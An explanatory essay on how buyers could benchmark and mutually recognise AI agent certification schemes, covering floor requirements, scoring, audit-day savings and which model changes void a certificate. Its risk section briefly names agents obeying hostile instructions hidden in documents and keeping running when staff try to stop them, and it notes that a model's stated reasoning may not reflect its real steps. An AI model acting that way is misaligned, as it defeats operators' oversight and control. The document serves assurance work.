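The bank, the hospital and the European public body that want the supplier's AI agent work with a health regulator. The regulator checks any agent that handles patient records, and the law allows it to use outside audits. Each of the four currently carries out its own 12-day audit of the supplier, and they want to know whether they could rely on any of three schemes instead. The management scheme audits how a company runs its AI work. The testing scheme tests the agent itself and checks a few of the company's procedures. Under the self-assessment scheme, the company answers a long questionnaire and publishes the answers.

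### The agent and its risks

The group first has to agree on what a certificate describes, which must be more than the underlying model. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists the model version, instructions, memory, tools, permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action among the things to assess. AIUC calls the tasks, users, data and limits within which an agent may work its "operating envelope". In this design the buyers set the envelope, rather than the vendor as under AIUC-1, because the buyers know what they will use the agent for.

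The four members will set up the agent differently, so the certificate covers a shared core of one model version, one set of basic instructions and one set of controls on tools. The core agent can look up records, fill in forms and send messages, but it needs a person's approval to move money or change a prescription.

Each member then lists the failures that would make it stop using the agent. Four appear on every list: the agent shows a record to the wrong person, acts beyond its authority, obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document, or keeps running when staff try to stop it. These become the benchmark's main risks. The benchmark leaves out wrong doses, which matter to the hospital but not to the bank, and unfair treatment of benefit claimants, which concerns only the public body. Leaving these risks out is safe only if somebody still checks for them, so the group records each one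 beside the name of the member responsible for it.

### Six floor requirements

A floor requirement must state a result and the evidence for it, because a supplier could meet a vague requirement with a policy document. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements. Optional requirements cause a similar problem. In AIUC-1, flagging risky outputs for human review and providing mechanisms for real-time intervention are both optional, so a buyer that needs a way to stop the agent would have to check whether the supplier had selected them.

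The group settles on six floors and compares the schemes with them.

| Floor requirement | Management scheme | Testing scheme | Self-assessment scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders test the agent on realistic tasks, and serious breaches are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 2. Outsiders attack the agent at least every three months, and the supplier fixes what they find | Not met | Met | Not met |
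| 3. Staff can stop the agent, and an outsider has watched them do it | Met | Met | Not met |
| 4. The supplier logs the agent's actions, and an outsider has sampled the logs | Met | Met | Not met |
| 5. The supplier must report serious incidents and important changes within two working days | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. An outside body checks the scheme's auditors, and the owner repeats one assessment in five at random | Met | Met | Not met |

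The first floor needs a sample size. Suppose the group wants only a 5% chance of passing an agent that commits a serious breach in one task per 1,000. A test of 3,000 tasks with no breaches allowed would achieve this, but an agent ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time by chance. A test of 4,750 tasks with one breach allowed gives the dangerous agent the same 5% chance of passing and fails the safer one only about 8% of the time. That seems worth the extra tasks. All the tasks in the test have to be varied, since 4,750 versions of one question would reveal little more than a single version.

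For the fourth floor, the logs should record which files the agent opened, which tools it used and who approved what. AIUC advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, because it may not reflect the steps the model actually took.

### Scoring the schemes

The group also gives each scheme three scores out of 100. The text score is the share of the benchmark's requirements that the scheme fully meets on paper. The evidence score is the share of those fully met requirements that an outsider checks in a suitable way. The third score comes from a checklist on how the scheme's owner chooses, observes and rechecks its auditors. Some members first propose passing any scheme whose three scores average at least 75.

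| Scheme | Text | Evidence | Oversight of auditors | Average | Floors met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 90 | 65 | 94 | 83 | 4 of 6 |
| Testing | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 6 of 6 |
| Self-assessment | 95 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 1 of 6 |

The management scheme has the best average, although no outsider has ever tried to make the agent leak a record. Its high scores for thorough text and well-supervised auditors offset the missing tests, but those strengths wouldn't protect a patient from a leak. Different weights don't solve the problem. If evidence counted double, the testing scheme would lead by 82.5 to 78.5, but the management scheme would still pass.

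Recognition therefore depends on the floors, not the averages. The group still publishes the three separate scores so that buyers can reward the stricter scheme.

### Full, partial or no recognition

The testing scheme gets full recognition, so all four members accept its certificate for the shared core. Its text score of 70 means that it omits nearly a third of the benchmark's requirements, but none of these is a floor. A member that cares about one of them can check it separately.

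The management scheme gets partial recognition, for floors 3 to 6. GFSI's food benchmark has no such category, but food schemes mostly inspect the same kinds of things, and AI schemes don't. An all-or-nothing rule would shut out every scheme that audits only management, and suppliers would have to repeat work that competent auditors had already done. Buyers in a hurry will read "partially recognised" as "recognised", which is a good argument against the category. To limit the confusion, the public list shows a management certificate as incomplete until the supplier adds the missing tests.

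The self-assessment scheme gets no recognition, despite having the best text of the three. Auditors can still use the answers to its questionnaire to find documents and plan interviews. If its owner began sending outsiders to check the answers, the scheme could apply again and would probably do well.

### Top-up audits

For a supplier with a management certificate, the top-up consists only of the tests for floors 1 and 2. The tester has to confirm that the agent is the version the management auditor saw. If the version differs, the tester has to repeat the checks affected by the difference. The top-up report names the certificate it completes and expires when that certificate does.

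STAR for AI, which adds AI controls to an ISO audit, is a working model of this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) also has auditors score how maturely a company manages those controls. A maturity score could help the supplier improve, but the group shouldn't accept a high score in place of a missing test.

Each member also needs its own top-up checks for risks the benchmark doesn't cover. The hospital tests doses, the public body looks at fairness to claimants, the bank checks compliance with its financial rules, and the regulator examines how the supplier would investigate harm to a patient.

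### How many days the supplier saves

Four audits of 12 days take 48 days. If 60% of the content is common to all four, an auditor can cover those 7.2 days' worth once, and each member adds 4.8 days for its own part:

7.2 + (4 × 4.8) = 26.4 days

That is a cut of 45%. With *n* members and a common share *c*, the cut is *c* × (1 − 1/*n*). With the same common share, two members would save 30% and a hundred would save less than 60%. The common share soon matters more than the number of members, since four members with 30% in common would save 22.5%. The group should measure that share in audit time, because one clause about testing can take longer to check than ten about policies.

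The 45% is too optimistic, because two of the 12 days go on planning and reporting, which every visit needs. One auditor covers the common part and one member's part in a normal 12-day visit. Each of the other three visits needs four days of checking and two of planning and reporting, which brings the total to 30 days. Random rechecks add an average of 1.6 days, because one supplier in five has the common part repeated, which takes eight days including planning and reporting.

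| Arrangement | Days | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate audits | 48 | None |
| Common content audited once | 26.4 | 45% |
| Planning and reporting included | 30 | 37.5% |
| Random rechecks added | 31.6 | 34% |
| Tests for floors 1 and 2 done as a separate visit | 33.6 | 30% |

The last row applies to a supplier with a management certificate. Its three days of tests move to a separate visit, which adds two days of planning and reporting. Partial recognition therefore preserves most of the saving. These figures cover the yearly audits but not the quarterly attacks.

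Running the benchmark also takes work. If assessing the schemes, visiting their owners and updating the list takes 250 working days a year, and each supplier saves 16.4 days, the group needs at least 16 suppliers to save any work overall. With five suppliers, the members would do better to share their audit reports without running a benchmark.

### Which changes void a certificate

A finding that staff know how to stop the agent can reasonably last a year, but a finding about how the agent behaves may lapse as soon as the model changes.

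*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows how quickly this happens. It examined fairness audits of language models accessed through a provider's service. Of the four models an auditor would have certified in September 2025, two had since been retired, a third had been removed from the access route the study used, and the fourth was due to shut down. Their successors showed the bias in different amounts, and in one case it appeared in a different decision. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Providers stated notice periods but could change them at will, and they failed to keep to them in both cases the study could check. They announced changes on a website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers wouldn't have known about them.

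The group therefore can't rely on an expiry date alone. It adapts AIUC's list of important changes and attaches a consequence to each.

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New model or version, further training, or different safety settings | Void until the agent passes floors 1 and 2 again |
| New tool, wider permission, higher limit or fewer human approvals | Doesn't cover the new ability, which the supplier must block until testers have tried it |
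| New basic instructions, memory or data source | Void after 30 days unless testers have repeated the affected tests |
| New kind of user or task | Doesn't cover the new use |
| Serious incident, or a new attack that works | Suspended until testers have found the cause and checked the repair |
| New screen design or office address | Still valid, and the supplier logs the change |

Most of these rules call for a partial reassessment, as AIUC recommends. Repeating the full assessment would be impractical, since Fin says an AIUC-1 certification usually takes roughly four to ten weeks. A supplier that changed its model three times a year could spend 12 to 30 weeks of that year being certified.

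Sometimes the supplier can't choose when to change models, for example if the model's provider retires a version at short notice. The hospital can't simply switch off an agent that its wards depend on, so the group lets the agent run on the new model for up to ten working days if a person approves every action. The public list shows the certificate as "restricted" during that time. The group doesn't allow extensions, because people who approve hundreds of actions a day soon stop reading them.

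The supplier also has to notice changes that nobody announces. It can give the agent the same 300 tasks every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. A large shift would suggest that the model has changed. This check won't detect a rise in serious breaches from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, so the supplier can use it to decide when to run a proper test, but not as a substitute for one.

### Expiry dates and revised standards

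If nothing changes, the results for floor 2 last three months and the rest of the certificate lasts a year. Zeltser advises buyers of AIUC-1-certified agents to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In this design, the public list gives the date of the latest test, so buyers don't have to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on audits of leading AI companies, similarly argues for "continuous, risk-responsive assurance".

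ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years, with yearly audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* call for independent audits at least once a year and for auditors to confirm that these audits cover material changes. Yearly audits are a sensible minimum for a company's procedures, but a model could be released and withdrawn between two of them.

The standards also change at different speeds. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, so it can respond to a new kind of attack within months, while the text of ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed since December 2023. But anyone who benchmarks AIUC-1 has to repeat part of the comparison four times a year. AIUC publishes a history of the changes, which helps.

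The group recognises a named version of each scheme. If a revision only adds requirements, recognition carries over to the new version. If a revision removes or rewords anything that a floor depends on, the group doesn't accept certificates against the new version until it has read the changes, which it gives itself 30 days to do. The group also keeps its own floors short and stable, and puts the test tasks and attack methods in an annex that it updates every quarter.

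The group can withdraw recognition from a scheme as well as from a certificate. If it does so only because the scheme's owner missed a deadline, existing certificates stay valid until they expire. If rechecks show that the scheme's auditors invented results or skipped tests, older certificates are suspect too, so the group marks them all as under review and has other testers recheck the highest-risk agents first.

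### Signs that a scheme is getting worse

A scheme that deserves recognition in the first year may no longer deserve it by the fifth. The Journal of Accountancy, for example, relays warnings that promises of "fast and easy" work threaten the credibility of SOC 2 and similar reports. The group recognises a scheme only if its owner supplies the figures needed to detect such a decline.

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
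|---|---|---|
| Clients move to the easiest scheme | Suppliers that switch, especially after a failed audit | The other scheme is cheaper or has auditors nearby |
| Pass rates rise but test results don't improve | First-time passes, compared with breaches in tests that use new private tasks | Suppliers have learned how to document their work |
| Rechecks find more failures | Serious faults that the first assessor missed | The second team has become better at finding faults |
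| Audits get shorter | Days of checking per audit, excluding planning | Suppliers' records are better organised |

Any one of these signs could have a harmless explanation, but that is much less likely when they appear together. If a scheme's pass rate rises from 70% to 90%, its audits shrink from ten days to six, and agents leak records as often as before, the auditors have most likely become more lenient.

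Rechecks give the most direct evidence, but the numbers will be small. Suppose a scheme's owner repeats 50 assessments a year and usually finds two with serious faults that the first assessor missed. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year in three, so a rise from two to three means little. Chance would produce eight or more in less than one year in a thousand. The group decides in advance that five will lead to questions and eight will lead to a suspension of new certificates, because agreeing on a limit would be much harder after a popular scheme had exceeded it.

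### How far to unify

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious arrangement than this one, with certification and assurance as "the unifying layer" between different countries' AI rules. Joint schemes would assess both the management system and the product and issue a certificate for each. International accreditation networks would extend mutual recognition to AI, and governments and large buyers would favour certified systems. The paper also calls for shared crosswalks and a narrow set of common standards that leaves room for national differences.

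The joint schemes are a good idea, and the worked example supports them because the management and testing schemes each supply much of what the other lacks. The evidence from other industries is weaker. Faveri and colleagues cite NanoDefine, a nanotechnology project that built verification methods into its standards. The comparison is limited because laboratories can measure the same material again and expect similar results, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the people who use it. Faveri and colleagues also cite the EU's INSPIRE Directive on environmental data, which is evidence against setting too many requirements too soon because its rigidity forced costly changes later.

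Faveri and colleagues also warn that nobody can retrofit certification once incompatible practices are entrenched. That seems too strong. Waiting may make agreement harder, but the big food retailers agreed on four schemes when more than 200 standards were already in use.

Others think it is too early to fix a benchmark. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government unit, interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature. At the time, ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval. Certification bodies now hold accreditation for it, but in 2025 the UK government still judged the assurance market too immature for full accreditation of firms.

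This objection is strong for tests but weak for the other floors. Testers still disagree about how to grade an agent that starts a harmful task and then stops, so a permanent pass mark would be a mistake. But a better understanding of AI seems unlikely to remove the need to stop an agent, keep logs or report a change of model. The group could start with floors 3 to 6 and run floors 1 and 2 as a one-year trial whose results don't affect recognition. The drawback is that the management scheme would get full recognition for a year without any outside tests, so the hospital should keep running its own. CDEI itself wanted discussions about certification to begin while standards were still developing.

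A third view is that schemes should coordinate but stay separate. Zenity sees an opportunity for "coordination, not consolidation" and suggests a shared registry, a standing liaison or a small industry body that tracks who is working on what. As a modest example, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that companies in the Alliance's registry can now add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries if they hold the certificate. A buyer can find both certificates in one place, and neither scheme had to change its requirements, but the supplier still goes through both audits in full. This kind of coordination takes little effort and is worth doing first. It doesn't compete with benchmarking, which also leaves the schemes separate.

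The more serious worry is who would write the floors. Zenity mapped 18 security initiatives and found Google and Microsoft in ten each and Anthropic in eight. It adds that their presence is unsurprising, because these companies run many of the models that the initiatives are trying to secure. It also notes that one alliance with over 100 participants excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Faveri and colleagues warn that narrow interests can capture standards and that small companies often have little say in them. Their report had funding from Google.org, and two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group. These ties show how hard it is to do this work without the large companies, though they don't discredit the report.

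Large developers could set the floor so low that they already meet it, or add paperwork that a company with 200 compliance staff barely notices and a company of ten can't afford. Excluding large developers altogether would be a mistake, because they know a great deal about how models fail. In the invented group, they can propose and criticise requirements in public, but only the four members vote. Patients' and consumers' representatives should probably have votes too, since the members bear only part of the harm when an agent goes wrong.

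The group can also try a draft floor on ten agents, five from large companies and five from small ones, and compare the results with what testers find. If the small companies fail only because of missing documents, and their agents leak no more records than the others, the group should rewrite the requirement. If all ten agents pass but testers can still get records out of three, the floor is too low.
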